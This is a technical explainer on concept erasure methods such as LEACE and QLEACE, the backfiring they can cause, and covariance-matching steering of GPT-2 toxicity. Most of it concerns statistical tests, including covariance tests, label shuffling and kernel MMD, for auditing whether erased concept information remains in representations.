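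Quirke and Belrose tested the idea that networks learn from differences in means and covariances before they use higher moments. If that is right, removing the low-order differences should slow learning. They edited the images rather than a network's internal representations, so x is a vector of pixel values and the label is what the image shows. They used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFARNet (another set of labelled photographs) and SVHN (house numbers from street scenes).

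They trained MLPs and LeNets (small convolutional networks) on all three datasets. They also trained two modern image architectures on CIFAR-10, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the attention-based Swin Transformer V2. They varied the networks' width and depth and averaged results over five random seeds.

Their main measure was description length, which is the area under the curve of the network's validation cross-entropy plotted against the size of its training set. The name comes from data compression, where the loss on new labels is the length of the message needed to send them to someone who has already trained the same network on the earlier examples. A longer description means the network needs more examples to learn the task, or never learns it well.

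The results below are for CIFAR-10, with every pixel coordinate scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. ALF-QLEACE and the gradient-based method both approximate QLEACE.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
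| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made the task much harder for the MLP, raising the description length from 7.14 to 11.41. The standard deviation was 0.00, so the MLP probably never improved on a constant guess. But for ConvNeXt, QLEACE cut the description length from 5.09 to 1.67.

### Backfiring

The loss curves show that QLEACE at first slowed ConvNeXt and Swin more than any other eraser, including LEACE. After about 16 epochs, or passes through the training data, their loss fell sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring* and attribute it to label information that QLEACE adds to the higher moments. A lower validation loss is only possible if the validation images carry the same information, so QLEACE must also have used their true labels to edit them.

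Description length covers the whole learning curve, so backfiring affects it differently in the two architectures. Swin's loss stayed high for so long that its description length was still higher than on unedited images. ConvNeXt's loss also dropped late, but its description length was lower than with any other eraser.

QLEACE can backfire with simple networks too. It did so for every two- or three-layer MLP on CIFARNet but not for MLPs on CIFAR-10, so the outcome depends on the data as well as the architecture. Some networks also fail to recover the concept from QLEACE's output. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, an MLP recovered only 9.3% of the erased classes' inputs.

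The timing of the drop matters when checking an erasure with a probe. Sixteen epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take thousands of steps at ordinary batch sizes, whereas Avitan and colleagues trained their probes for at most 200 steps. If training stopped before the drop, QLEACE would appear to have worked better than LEACE, but longer training would reverse that result.

EleutherAI had already reported that, in preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the output of Oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It advises against training deep networks on such output and suggests that the method is most useful for editing the activations of a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces that the edit leaves. A newly trained probe can learn to use those traces, so its accuracy after a label-dependent edit may reflect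 information the eraser added as well as information it failed to remove.

### What the approximations leave behind

ALF-QLEACE, short for approximate label-free QLEACE, avoids the problem by applying the same map to every input. It first applies LEACE and then deletes directions one at a time:

1. Compute each class's covariance matrix and the average of these matrices.
2. Subtract the average from each class's matrix.
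3. Find the direction with the largest absolute difference in variance, across all classes.
4. Delete that direction from every input, recompute the matrices, and repeat.

With two classes, each covariance matrix differs from the average by half the covariance gap ΔΣ. The procedure therefore selects the same directions as the later method CovMatch, which stops after two directions. Quirke and Belrose show a photograph of a ship after an ALF-QLEACE edit that removes 15 dimensions, and the ship is noticeably harder to recognise. Differences in variance along the directions that are not removed remain, as do differences in higher moments.

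In most of Quirke and Belrose's experiments, description length was lower after ALF-QLEACE than after LEACE alone, even though ALF-QLEACE begins by applying LEACE. The extra deletions cannot have added information, so they must have made the remaining information easier to learn. They suspected that deleting directions of very high variance partially normalises the data. If so, normalising the images beforehand should remove the effect. In the table above, which uses normalised images, the effect is absent for the MLP and LeNet, but ConvNeXt still has a shorter description length after ALF-QLEACE than after LEACE.

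A shorter description length may therefore mean that the edited data contain more information about the class, or only that the network learns from them more quickly. The drop to 1.67 is far larger than any the label-free erasers produced, so added information is the more likely explanation in that case.

The gradient-based method edits the dataset directly. It starts from the original images and uses an optimiser to adjust all the pixels so as to reduce a weighted sum of three terms:

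- the squared distances between the class means and the overall mean
- the squared distances between the class covariances and the overall covariance
- the squared distance between the edited and original images.

A further constraint keeps pixel values within the valid range. The images remain easy to recognise, and almost no quadratic information about the class is left. But the method produces only an edited dataset, not a map that can be applied to new images.

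It increased description length in every architecture, with no sign of backfiring. The increase for MLPs was smaller than with QLEACE, and Quirke and Belrose suggest that some quadratic information may have survived. These experiments are the only evidence that the method is safe. The data processing inequality doesn't cover it, because the changes to each image depend on the image's class.

The paper is inconsistent about which methods backfire. Its conclusion urges caution because of backfiring in "all of our quadratic concept erasure methods", but its results section reports backfiring only for QLEACE, and states that the gradient-based method did not produce it and that ALF-QLEACE cannot. The measurements mostly support the results section. The closest to an exception is ConvNeXt on normalised CIFAR-10, where description length was 4.92 after ALF-QLEACE, slightly below the 5.09 for unedited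 images. This would count as backfiring only if the term covered any improvement, even one without added information.

### How much a label-free eraser must delete

A linear map that doesn't use the label can make two covariance matrices exactly equal, but it has to discard much of the representation. If the map multiplies every representation by a matrix P, the difference between the covariances changes from ΔΣ to PΔΣPᵀ, which must be zero for them to be equal.

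If class 1 has the larger variance in every direction, P must be 0, which removes everything. If class 1 varies more in some directions and less in others, combining them can cancel the differences. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variance gaps of +1 and −1, their sum has the same variance in both classes, so the eraser can keep the sum and discard the rest. Each cancellation combines one direction of each kind into a single kept direction. When ΔΣ has no zero eigenvalues, P can therefore keep at most half of the dimensions, and fewer if one class has the larger variance in most directions.

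An earlier method lets the user control this trade-off. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) projects data so that demographic groups have equal means, and offers a variant that also brings their covariances closer together. Smaller values of a parameter l make the covariances more similar, while at its maximum of d − 1 the variant is the same as the standard method. In one illustration, the standard method left the groups with very different covariances, while the variant with l at half the dimension hid the group differences. Nonlinear classifiers were also fairer when trained on the variant's output than on the standard method's.

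### Matching covariances to steer a model

Singh and colleagues had derived the same kind of transport map in 2024 for steering, which means changing a model's representations to change its behaviour. Erasing a concept can be the wrong goal for steering, because a model that can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. It is better to move the representations of toxic text towards those of non-toxic text.

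Their method does not change the target class and moves only the other one. If only the means must match, the smallest edit is to add the difference between the class means, which earlier researchers had used as a steering vector. If the covariances must also match, the smallest affine edit is Tᵢ with the target class's mean and covariance in place of m and S.

With two classes, QLEACE moves both classes along the same paths until they meet. A point in class 0 travels a fraction λ₁ of the way to where the steering map would send it, and a point in class 1 travels a fraction λ₀ of the way in the opposite direction. When the classes are equally common, this halves the expected squared movement compared with moving one class all the way.

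*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses the same formula to explain when a steering vector is enough. If the covariances are equal, the transport map reduces to adding a fixed vector, but if they differ substantially, the full affine map is needed.

Singh and colleagues tested both edits on a large version of GPT-2, which continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts 25 times each. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of every continuation.

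| Edit | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Means matched | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Means and covariances matched | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |

Matching covariances reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity, which indicates less fluent text. The best existing method in the comparison, which requires additional training, reduced the toxicity score to 0.21. In another experiment, which aimed to reduce a sentiment classifier's bias between two dialects of American English, matching the covariances gave about the same result as matching only the means. *MidSteer* describes distribution matching as suited to tasks that the classes' means and covariances fully describe. Its own method, which switches one concept for another, uses the covariance between the representation and the label and is designed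 to leave everything else unchanged.

### Using a predicted label

A half-written sentence has no toxicity label, so Singh and colleagues had to estimate one during generation. They applied the edit whenever the representation was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one, which worked better than using a trained classifier.

An estimated label depends only on the representation, so the edit does too, and by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the true label. But it may not remove any either, as the example with the values ±1 and ±2 shows. The best prediction is A for ±1 and B for ±2. Using these predictions instead of the true labels, QLEACE maps ±1 to ±1.34 and ±2 to ±1.59. The variance gap shrinks from 2.4 to 0.59, but a classifier can still tell the two magnitudes apart and remains 90% accurate.

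Cai and colleagues found a similar effect with ERASE-M, which transports the inputs that the model itself assigns to an erased class. It then moves each input a little further so that the model confidently predicts its new class. When only the transported inputs received this step, an MLP could recover an entire erased class. Applying the step to all inputs kept recovery low.

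## How can moments be compared directly, and when does sampling noise hide a difference?

An auditor can also check for information left after erasure without training a probe, by estimating each class's moments from labelled examples and comparing first the means, then the covariances and higher moments. This avoids the training failures that probably produced some of the zeros in the study by Avitan and colleagues. But moments estimated from finite samples differ even when the two distributions are identical, and in thousands of dimensions these chance differences can be larger than the real ones.

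Mistral-7B has width d = 4,096, and Avitan and colleagues had about 3,600 examples per class for fitting each eraser. This width gives 4,096 means, 8.4 million distinct second moments, 11.5 billion distinct third moments and 11.7 trillion distinct fourth moments. At four bytes each, the third moments fill 46 gigabytes and the fourth 47 terabytes. An auditor can compare the means and second moments in full, but usually has to summarise the higher moments.

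### Comparing means and covariances

The obvious statistic for comparing means is the squared distance between the two class averages, but sampling noise inflates it. Suppose the d coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the true means are equal. With n examples per class, the squared distance between the averages is still about 2d/n, or 2.3 here.

Working with pairs of examples removes this bias. The average of xᵀy over pairs of different examples from one class estimates the squared length of that class's mean. Over pairs from different classes, it estimates the inner product of the two means. The squared distance is therefore

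‖m₁ − m₀‖² = (average within class 1) + (average within class 0) − 2 (average between classes),

apart from sampling error. Because no example is paired with itself, the noise no longer adds up. When the true means are equal, the estimate varies around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.05.

For the covariance gap ΔΣ, the auditor must also decide how to reduce a whole matrix to one number. Three norms are in common use:

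- The spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which is the largest difference in variance along any single direction.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it adds up many small differences.
- The max norm is the largest single entry in absolute value.

*scikit-covtest*, a software package for covariance tests (Talbot, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the choice of norm with two correlation matrices on ten coordinates. One has a single pair with a correlation of 0.9, and the other has a correlation of 0.134 between every pair. Both are equally far from the identity in Frobenius norm. The distance in max norm is 6.7 times larger for the single strong correlation, while the distance in spectral norm is 1.3 times larger for the many weak ones, because they all add up along the same direction.

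### Noise in the largest eigenvalue

Suppose that the true covariance is the identity matrix, so every direction has variance 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance still spread out. For large d and n, the Marchenko–Pastur law places the nonzero ones between

(1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ = d/n.

With 3,600 examples, γ is 1.14 and the upper limit is about 4.3, so some direction appears to have more than four times its true variance. At least 497 eigenvalues are exactly zero, because 3,600 centred examples span at most 3,599 dimensions.

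The difference between two such matrices is just as misleading. By the same theory, the extreme eigenvalues of the estimated difference are about +3.6 and −3.6, although the true difference is zero. With only 1,200 examples per class, roughly the size of the test split used by Avitan and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of each sample covariance rises to 8.1.

A real difference has to stand out from this noise. Suppose that one direction has variance λ and all the others have variance 1. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if λ exceeds 1 + √γ, which is 2.07 here. Above this threshold, it settles near

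λ (1 + γ / (λ − 1)).

If λ is 3, the sample eigenvalue is about 4.7, just above the noise, and the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is only 0.46. If λ is 2, no eigenvalue stands out from the noise. *Sparse PCA* (2024) states that below the threshold, the top eigenvector is perpendicular to the true direction in the limit, so it gives no information about that direction. CovMatch chooses its two directions from a noisy estimate of this kind.

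The noise comes from searching over all directions. An auditor who already knew the right direction could estimate the difference between variances of 1 and 2 with a standard error of 0.05, and the difference would be 19 standard errors. A better search method cannot remove the problem entirely. *Minimax rates in variance and covariance changepoint testing* (Moen, 2024) studies the related task of detecting a change in covariance partway through a sequence. It derives a lower bound, in spectral norm, on the change that any test can reliably detect, and this bound implies that detection is very difficult in high dimensions.

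### Effective rank

The identity matrix is close to the worst case because every direction contributes equally to the noise. Avitan and colleagues assume that real representations concentrate near a lower-dimensional surface. If a few directions carry most of the variance, a covariance estimate can be accurate with far fewer than d examples.

Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, made this precise for normally distributed data. The relevant quantity is the effective rank,

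r = tr(Σ) / ‖Σ‖,

which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. They proved that the expected error of the sample covariance, in spectral norm, is proportional to

‖Σ‖ · max(√(r/n), r/n),

within constant factors that don't depend on the dimension. For the identity matrix, r equals d. If the variances instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, r is only 8.9 at d = 4,096. With 3,600 examples, the error then falls from more than the largest variance to about 5% of it.

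This helps only with differences in high-variance directions. In the same example, an error of 0.05 is as large as the variance of the 20th direction. If a concept doubled the variance of the 100th direction from 0.01 to 0.02, the error would hide the difference, although a classifier could still use it.

The auditor could whiten the data first, so that every direction has variance 1 and doubling the variance counts equally in any direction. But whitening also raises the effective rank back to d, so the sampling noise returns to its level in the identity case.

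### Tests for equal covariance matrices

The classical likelihood-ratio test compares the determinants of the sample covariance matrices with that of the pooled one. It is undefined when d exceeds the number of examples in either class, and it starts to fail when d is still well below that number. In simulations from *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices* (Li and Chen, 2012), it wrongly rejected equal covariances in all 1,000 runs with 40 dimensions and 60 examples per class.

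Li and Chen's own test estimates the squared Frobenius norm of the gap. It follows the same recipe as the unbiased comparison of means, but squares each inner product. For centred examples x and y drawn independently from classes a and b, (xᵀy)² averages to tr(ΣₐΣ_b), so

‖ΔΣ‖² = (average within class 1) + (average within class 0) − 2 (average between classes)

again holds apart from sampling error. The test needs only inner products between examples and never builds a d × d matrix.

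In the running example, the plain squared Frobenius norm of the estimated gap would be about 9,300 even if the true gap were zero. Li and Chen's statistic varies around zero in that case, with a standard deviation of

2 (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) tr(Σ²) ≈ 4.6.

At the 5% level, the test rejects equality when the statistic exceeds about 7.5.

More dimensions can increase this test's power when the difference is spread across them. In Li and Chen's simulations with 50 normally distributed examples per class, power was 75% at 32 dimensions and 85% at 700. With 100 examples per class, power was at least 99% for every number of dimensions they tried.

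In *Two-Sample Covariance Matrix Testing and Support Recovery*, Cai, Liu and Xia (2013) designed a test for the opposite case, where only a few entries differ. They divide the difference in each entry by its estimated standard error, square the result, and take the largest value over all entries. When the covariances are equal, this maximum approaches a known extreme-value distribution. At d = 4,096, one entry must differ by about 5.8 standard errors for the test to reject at the 5% level.

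Searching 8.4 million entries raises the difference needed for detection only modestly, because that difference scales as √(log d / n). Cai, Liu and Xia prove that no test can improve on this rate. Their method also identifies which entries differ, but the result depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the representation can turn a large difference in one entry into small differences across thousands. Li and Chen's statistic doesn't change under rotation.

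The table compares the two tests with a third, which is based on the largest eigenvalue of the gap. Both classes are normally distributed with mean zero and have 3,600 examples each, and class 0 has identity covariance. The accuracy column gives the accuracy of a classifier that knows both distributions exactly, when the classes are equally common.

| How class 1 differs | Best accuracy | Frobenius norm | Largest eigenvalue | Largest entry |
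|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of coordinates has correlation 0.2 | 53% | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| One direction, spread evenly over all coordinates, has variance 3 | 63% | Usually missed | Detected | Missed |
| Every pair of coordinates has covariance +0.001 or −0.001, with random signs | 93% | Detected | Missed | Missed |

The last row is the most worrying for an audit, because an auditor who looked only at the leading eigenvalues or the largest entries would conclude that the covariances matched. Each covariance differs by about one twenty-fifth of its standard error, and no single direction's variance differs by more than 0.13. But the sum of the squared differences is 16.8, well above Li and Chen's threshold, and the best classifier is right 93% of the time.

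### When the thresholds are wrong

These thresholds rely on assumptions that representations may not satisfy. Li and Chen's test treats its statistic as normally distributed, which requires that the covariance not be dominated by a few directions: tr(Σ⁴) must be negligible compared with tr(Σ²)². At d = 4,096, the ratio is 0.0002 for the identity matrix but 0.40 for a spectrum that decays as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Such decay makes covariances easier to estimate, but it also makes this threshold unreliable.

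*Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Zhang, Wang and Zhu, 2022) reports simulations of tests that should have a 5% false-positive rate. The actual rate was as high as 13.6% with Li and Chen's method and as low as 0% with that of Cai, Liu and Xia. An audit whose test rejects too often would report leakage that isn't there, while one whose test rejects too rarely would have little chance of finding a weak difference.

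Zhang and colleagues proved that the null distribution of a statistic like Li and Chen's approaches, in general, a mixture of a normal variable and squared normal variables. The limit is purely normal only when no eigenvalue dominates. Fitting a chi-square distribution to the mixture controlled errors better in their simulations, but their proof that the fitted parameters converge assumes that the sample size grows in proportion to d².

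*Two sample test for covariance matrices in ultra-high dimension* (Ding, Hu and Wang, 2023) introduced a later test for data with far more dimensions than examples. It makes fewer assumptions, requiring no particular distribution or covariance structure, but compares only the eigenvalues near a reference value. The test repeatedly draws three subsets of equal size, two from the larger class and one from the smaller. The reference value is the median sample eigenvalue of one of the larger class's subsets, and the test compares the other two subsets' eigenvalues near it.

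The test uses only eigenvalues, so it cannot distinguish a covariance matrix from a rotated copy. If class 0 has variances 1 and 4 along two directions and class 1 has variances 4 and 1, the eigenvalues are the same, although the classes are easy to tell apart.

Projecting the representations onto a few directions makes the classical methods usable again. Talbot and colleagues simulated two 20-dimensional normal distributions with different strengths of correlation. Box's test, a likelihood-ratio method from 1949, detected the difference 80% of the time with a sample size of 200 and every time with 400, and its false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. An auditor who projects onto 20 directions must choose them well, using separate data.

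### Calibration by shuffling labels

Shuffling the concept labels gives a threshold without a formula for the null distribution. The procedure works for any of the statistics above:

1. Compute the statistic on the edited representations with their true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, keeping the class sizes fixed, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times and count the number b of results at least as large as the original.
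4. Report the p-value (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If the two class-conditional distributions are identical and the examples are independent, every assignment of labels to representations is equally likely. The p-value from shuffling the labels is therefore 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, whatever the dimension or shape of the distribution. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For statistics built from inner products, the auditor computes the products once and reuses them for every shuffle.

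The permutation test's guarantee applies to the hypothesis that the classes have identical distributions, not just equal covariances. A small p-value therefore shows that the classes differ, but not necessarily in covariance. Subtracting each class's mean before shuffling keeps a leftover mean difference from looking like a covariance gap, but the guarantee then holds only approximately. Examples that aren't independent, such as several responses to one prompt, need a shuffle that accounts for their grouping.

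Testing several norms and orders in one audit raises the chance of a false alarm. Talbot and colleagues' package includes the Romano–Wolf correction, which adjusts for this using the shuffled values of all the statistics together. Because it accounts for the overlap between tests, it usually loses less power than a correction that treats them as unrelated.

The package's documentation also shows a simple way to check thresholds that come from formulas. Talbot and colleagues randomly split images of the handwritten digit 0 into two groups and tested whether the groups' covariances differed. Any rejection is a false alarm. An auditor can do the same with the representations of a single class, which have the same heavy tails and dominant directions as the data in the real comparison.

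### Why the fitting data cannot serve for the audit

Shuffling labels fails if the audit reuses the examples used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the class means exactly equal on those examples, so the observed distance between them is zero. Shuffling the labels creates groups whose means differ by chance, so every shuffled distance is larger than the observed one, and the p-value is 1 whatever the true means are.

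The same bias affects covariances. CovMatch deletes the directions with the largest estimated gaps, including any that looked large only by chance, so the gap that remains on the fitting data is smaller than it would be on new inputs. QLEACE equalises the two sample covariances completely. Auditing either eraser on its fitting data would measure how well it fitted that sample and reveal little about new inputs.

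Choosing a direction and measuring the difference along it on the same data causes the opposite error, a difference that isn't real. In the identity example, the variance difference along the top eigenvector of the estimated gap is 3.6 on the examples used to compute it. On fresh examples, the expected difference along that direction is zero, with a standard error of 0.03.

A full audit therefore needs three separate sets of examples, one to fit the eraser, one to choose directions or tuning settings, and one to compute the final statistic. Avitan and colleagues' three-way split would work if the auditor used the second set to choose directions. Splitting the data makes the final test noisier, however. With 1,200 examples per class instead of 3,600, the standard deviation of Li and Chen's statistic rises from 4.6 to 13.7.

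### Third and fourth moments along chosen directions

To compare higher moments between classes, the auditor can project each representation x onto a direction u, which gives a single number uᵀx, and standardise these numbers within each class. Their third moment is then the skewness, which measures asymmetry, and their fourth is the kurtosis, which is large when extreme values are common.

Estimates of higher-order moments are noisier. For normal data with variance 1 and 3,600 examples per class, the standard error of the difference between classes is 0.024 for the mean, 0.033 for the variance, 0.058 for the skewness and 0.115 for the kurtosis. Heavy tails add more noise at the higher orders, because the error of an estimated fourth moment depends on the eighth moment.

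Random directions are usually a poor choice because each one mixes thousands of coordinates, and sums of many weakly dependent quantities are close to normal even when the individual coordinates are not. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates are independent and each follows the earlier example, ±1 in class 0 and normal in class 1. The kurtosis then differs between the classes by 2, or 17 standard errors, along any single coordinate, but by only about 0.0015, or roughly one-eightieth of a standard error, along a typical random direction.

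More promising candidates include the original coordinates, the leading eigenvectors of the covariance gap, and the directions in which a probe's prediction changes fastest. The auditor can also search for the direction with the largest difference in skewness or kurtosis, as long as the final comparison uses fresh examples. Raising the inner products in Li and Chen's statistic to the third or fourth power, instead of the second, compares all moments of that order at once. This amounts to using a polynomial kernel.

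### Agreement up to a fixed order

Even with unlimited data, finding that two distributions match on any finite number of moments does not prove they are the same. The ±1 coordinate above matches the normal distribution's first three moments, and for any number m, some distribution on m values matches its first 2m − 1 moments. For m = 3, that distribution takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. In the table, class 0 has this distribution and class 1 has the normal distribution.

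| Moment | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 3 |
| Sixth | 9 | 15 |

All odd moments are zero in both classes, so the first five moments agree, but a classifier can still separate the classes without error. The same problem occurs in practice with QLEACE, whose output can pass every check on means and covariances while a neural network still predicts the concept from it.

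In many dimensions, the classes can also differ in a single high-order moment. Suppose every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability in both classes. In class 0 all the coordinates are independent, while in class 1 the product of four particular coordinates is always +1. Any three coordinates are still independent in class 1, so the classes agree on all moments up to order three. A classifier that multiplies those four coordinates reaches 75% accuracy.

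With 3,600 examples per class, the average of that product differs between the classes by 60 standard errors, so sampling noise doesn't hide the difference. The difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know which of the roughly 12 trillion sets of four coordinates to check. If the rule involves eight coordinates, the classes have the same moments up to order seven, and there are about 2 × 10²⁴ sets to search.

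## How does an MMD test work, and what does the choice of kernel decide?

A kernel test can compare billions of moments at once without computing each one. It starts from a list of features φ(x) for each representation x, averages the lists within each class, and measures the distance between the two averages. If the features are just the coordinates of x, the averages are the class means. Adding every product of two coordinates includes the second moments, and adding longer products includes higher moments.

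The list may be very long or even infinite, but the distance depends only on inner products between lists. A kernel k(x, y) computes the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) directly from the representations x and y. For example, if φ(x) lists all products xᵢxⱼ of two coordinates, the kernel is (xᵀy)². At d = 4,096, each list has 16.8 million entries, but computing the kernel only requires squaring the ordinary inner product of x and y.

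Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built a general test on this idea. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two average feature vectors. Let x and x′ be independent draws from class 1, and y and y′ independent draws from class 0. Expanding the squared distance gives

MMD² = ‖E φ(x) − E φ(y)‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

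If the kernel scores similarity, MMD² measures how much more alike two members of the same class are, on average, than two members of different classes.

The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest difference between the two class averages among all weighted sums of the features whose squared weights add up to at most 1. The weighted sum that attains this maximum is called the witness function. Its value at each point t is proportional to E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), so it shows where the classes differ. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances. It was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

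### The estimate and the test

With n₁ examples x₁, x₂, … from class 1 and n₀ examples y₁, y₂, … from class 0, the unbiased estimate of MMD² is

[1 / n₁(n₁ − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n₀(n₀ − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / n₁n₀] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums run over pairs of different examples and the third over all pairs between the classes. This is the same recipe as the unbiased comparison of means, with k(x, y) in place of xᵀy. The estimate can be negative, because it varies around zero when the classes are identical.

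An auditor would use it as follows:

1. Apply the eraser to labelled examples that played no part in fitting it.
2. Choose a kernel without looking at which example has which label.
3. Compute the kernel for every pair of examples, and from these values the estimate.
4. Shuffle the labels to find the threshold, as for the moment statistics.
5. Conclude that the classes still differ if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

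Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for every distribution without shuffling, but these are too high to be useful. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and 100 examples per class, one such threshold at the 5% level is 0.69. On gene-activity data from healthy and tumour tissue, with a sample size of 25, both tests that used these thresholds missed the difference in every run. When the threshold came from resampling the pooled data instead, the same statistic missed the difference in 1% of runs.

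For a concept with more than two classes, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, sum MMD² over all pairs of classes. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also handles continuous concepts. It uses one kernel for representations and another for labels, and equals the squared MMD between the joint distribution of representations and labels and the product of their marginal distributions. For two equally common classes, with a label kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC is MMD² divided by 8.

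### Linear and polynomial kernels

With the linear kernel xᵀy, MMD² is the squared distance between the class means. LEACE makes that distance zero, so an MMD test with this kernel can then detect only errors in estimating the means. Yan and Zhang (2022) point out in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* that the distance-based kernel −‖x − y‖² also reduces the statistic to a comparison of means.

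The polynomial kernel (xᵀy + c)ᵏ, with c > 0, brings in moments up to order k. By the binomial theorem it is a sum of the terms (xᵀy)ʲ for j from 0 to k, and the features behind each term are all the products of j coordinates. Write Δⱼ for the difference between the two classes' moments of order j, arranged in an array, and ‖Δⱼ‖² for the sum of its squared entries. Then

MMD² = Σⱼ C(k, j) cᵏ⁻ʲ ‖Δⱼ‖²,

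where C(k, j) is the binomial coefficient. Every weight is positive, so MMD² is zero exactly when the classes agree on all moments up to order k. By the theorem of Quirke and Belrose, this is also the condition under which no polynomial predictor of degree k improves on a constant guess.

Without the constant c, the kernel (xᵀy)² compares only second moments, so a coordinate that is always 1 in one class and always −1 in the other gives an MMD of zero. The constant and the scale of the data also determine the relative weight of moments of different orders. Doubling every coordinate multiplies the second-order term by 16 and the fourth-order term by 256.

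The table compares four kernels on three one-dimensional examples from earlier, whose classes first differ at the second, fourth and sixth moments respectively. The three-valued distribution takes the values 0, √3 and −√3.

| Kernel | N(0,1) and N(0,4) | ±1 and N(0,1) | Three values and N(0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (xy + 1)² | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (xy + 1)⁴ | 2,079 | 4 | 0 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 0.094 | 0.044 | 0.011 |

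The numbers are comparable only within a row, because kernels with larger values also have noisier estimates. Estimates from high-degree polynomial kernels are especially noisy when the data have heavy tails. In the quartic kernel, for example, a point ten times as far from the origin can count ten thousand times as much. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any one pair of points.

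### How a Gaussian kernel weights the moments

The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is the bandwidth. It is close to 1 for representations much closer together than σ and close to 0 for those several bandwidths apart. To see how it treats each order of moment, expand the squared distance as ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2xᵀy. The kernel then splits into three factors:

k(x, y) = w(x) · w(y) · exp(xᵀy / σ²), with w(x) = exp(−‖x‖² / 2σ²).

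The exponential series turns the last factor into a sum of (xᵀy)ʲ / (j! σ²ʲ) over all j from zero upwards. Each term is a polynomial kernel of a single order, so

MMD² = Σⱼ ‖Δ̃ⱼ‖² / (j! σ²ʲ).

Here Δ̃ⱼ is the difference between the classes' damped moments of order j, in which each example is weighted by w(x). Examples much farther than σ from the origin get very little weight. The j = 0 term compares the classes' average values of w, and so reflects how often each class's examples lie far from the origin.

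The weights 1/(j! σ²ʲ) are all positive, so MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if every damped moment agrees. Damping makes the tails so light that the full set of damped moments determines the distribution, even for distributions such as the log-normal, which shares all its ordinary moments with other distributions. The MMD is therefore zero only when the two distributions are identical. A kernel with this property is called characteristic. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) lists the inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels as other common examples, and Gretton and colleagues name the Laplace kernel.

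A characteristic kernel doesn't guarantee that an MMD test will detect a difference from a limited sample. Gretton and colleagues give an example in which no test can reliably detect the difference. In it, a distribution q picks at random from m² points that were drawn from another distribution, p. The two are very different, since q takes only m² values. But in about 60% of cases, m draws from q contain no repeats and look exactly like m draws from p.

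The weights also fall steeply with the order of the moment when the bandwidth σ is large. For the three-valued distribution, which matches the normal up to the fifth moment, MMD² drops from 0.011 at bandwidth 1 to about 7 × 10⁻¹³ at bandwidth 10. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, note that a kernel restricted to the relevant features can be more powerful in practice than a characteristic one. An auditor who suspects a covariance gap might do better with a quadratic kernel, although it would miss differences that appear only in higher moments.

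### A variance difference at four bandwidths

The example of N(0,1) and N(0,4) allows an exact calculation. The difference between two independent draws is normal with mean zero. Its variance v is 2 if both draws come from the first class, 8 if both come from the second, and 5 if there is one from each. The average of the Gaussian kernel over such a difference is 1/√(1 + v/σ²). At bandwidth 1,

MMD² = 1/√3 + 1/√9 − 2/√6 = 0.577 + 0.333 − 0.816 ≈ 0.094.

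About 72% of this comes from the j = 0 term, because the second class has more values far from the origin, where w is small. The second-order term contributes almost nothing, because damping removes so much of the second class's tails that the two damped second moments are nearly equal, at 0.354 and 0.358. So at a narrow bandwidth, the orders in the series no longer correspond to the ordinary moments.

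At bandwidth 10, the damping is slight and they do correspond. For two classes with equal means and a wide bandwidth, the leading part of MMD² is

[ ½ ‖ΔΣ‖² + ¼ (tr ΔΣ)² ] / σ⁴,

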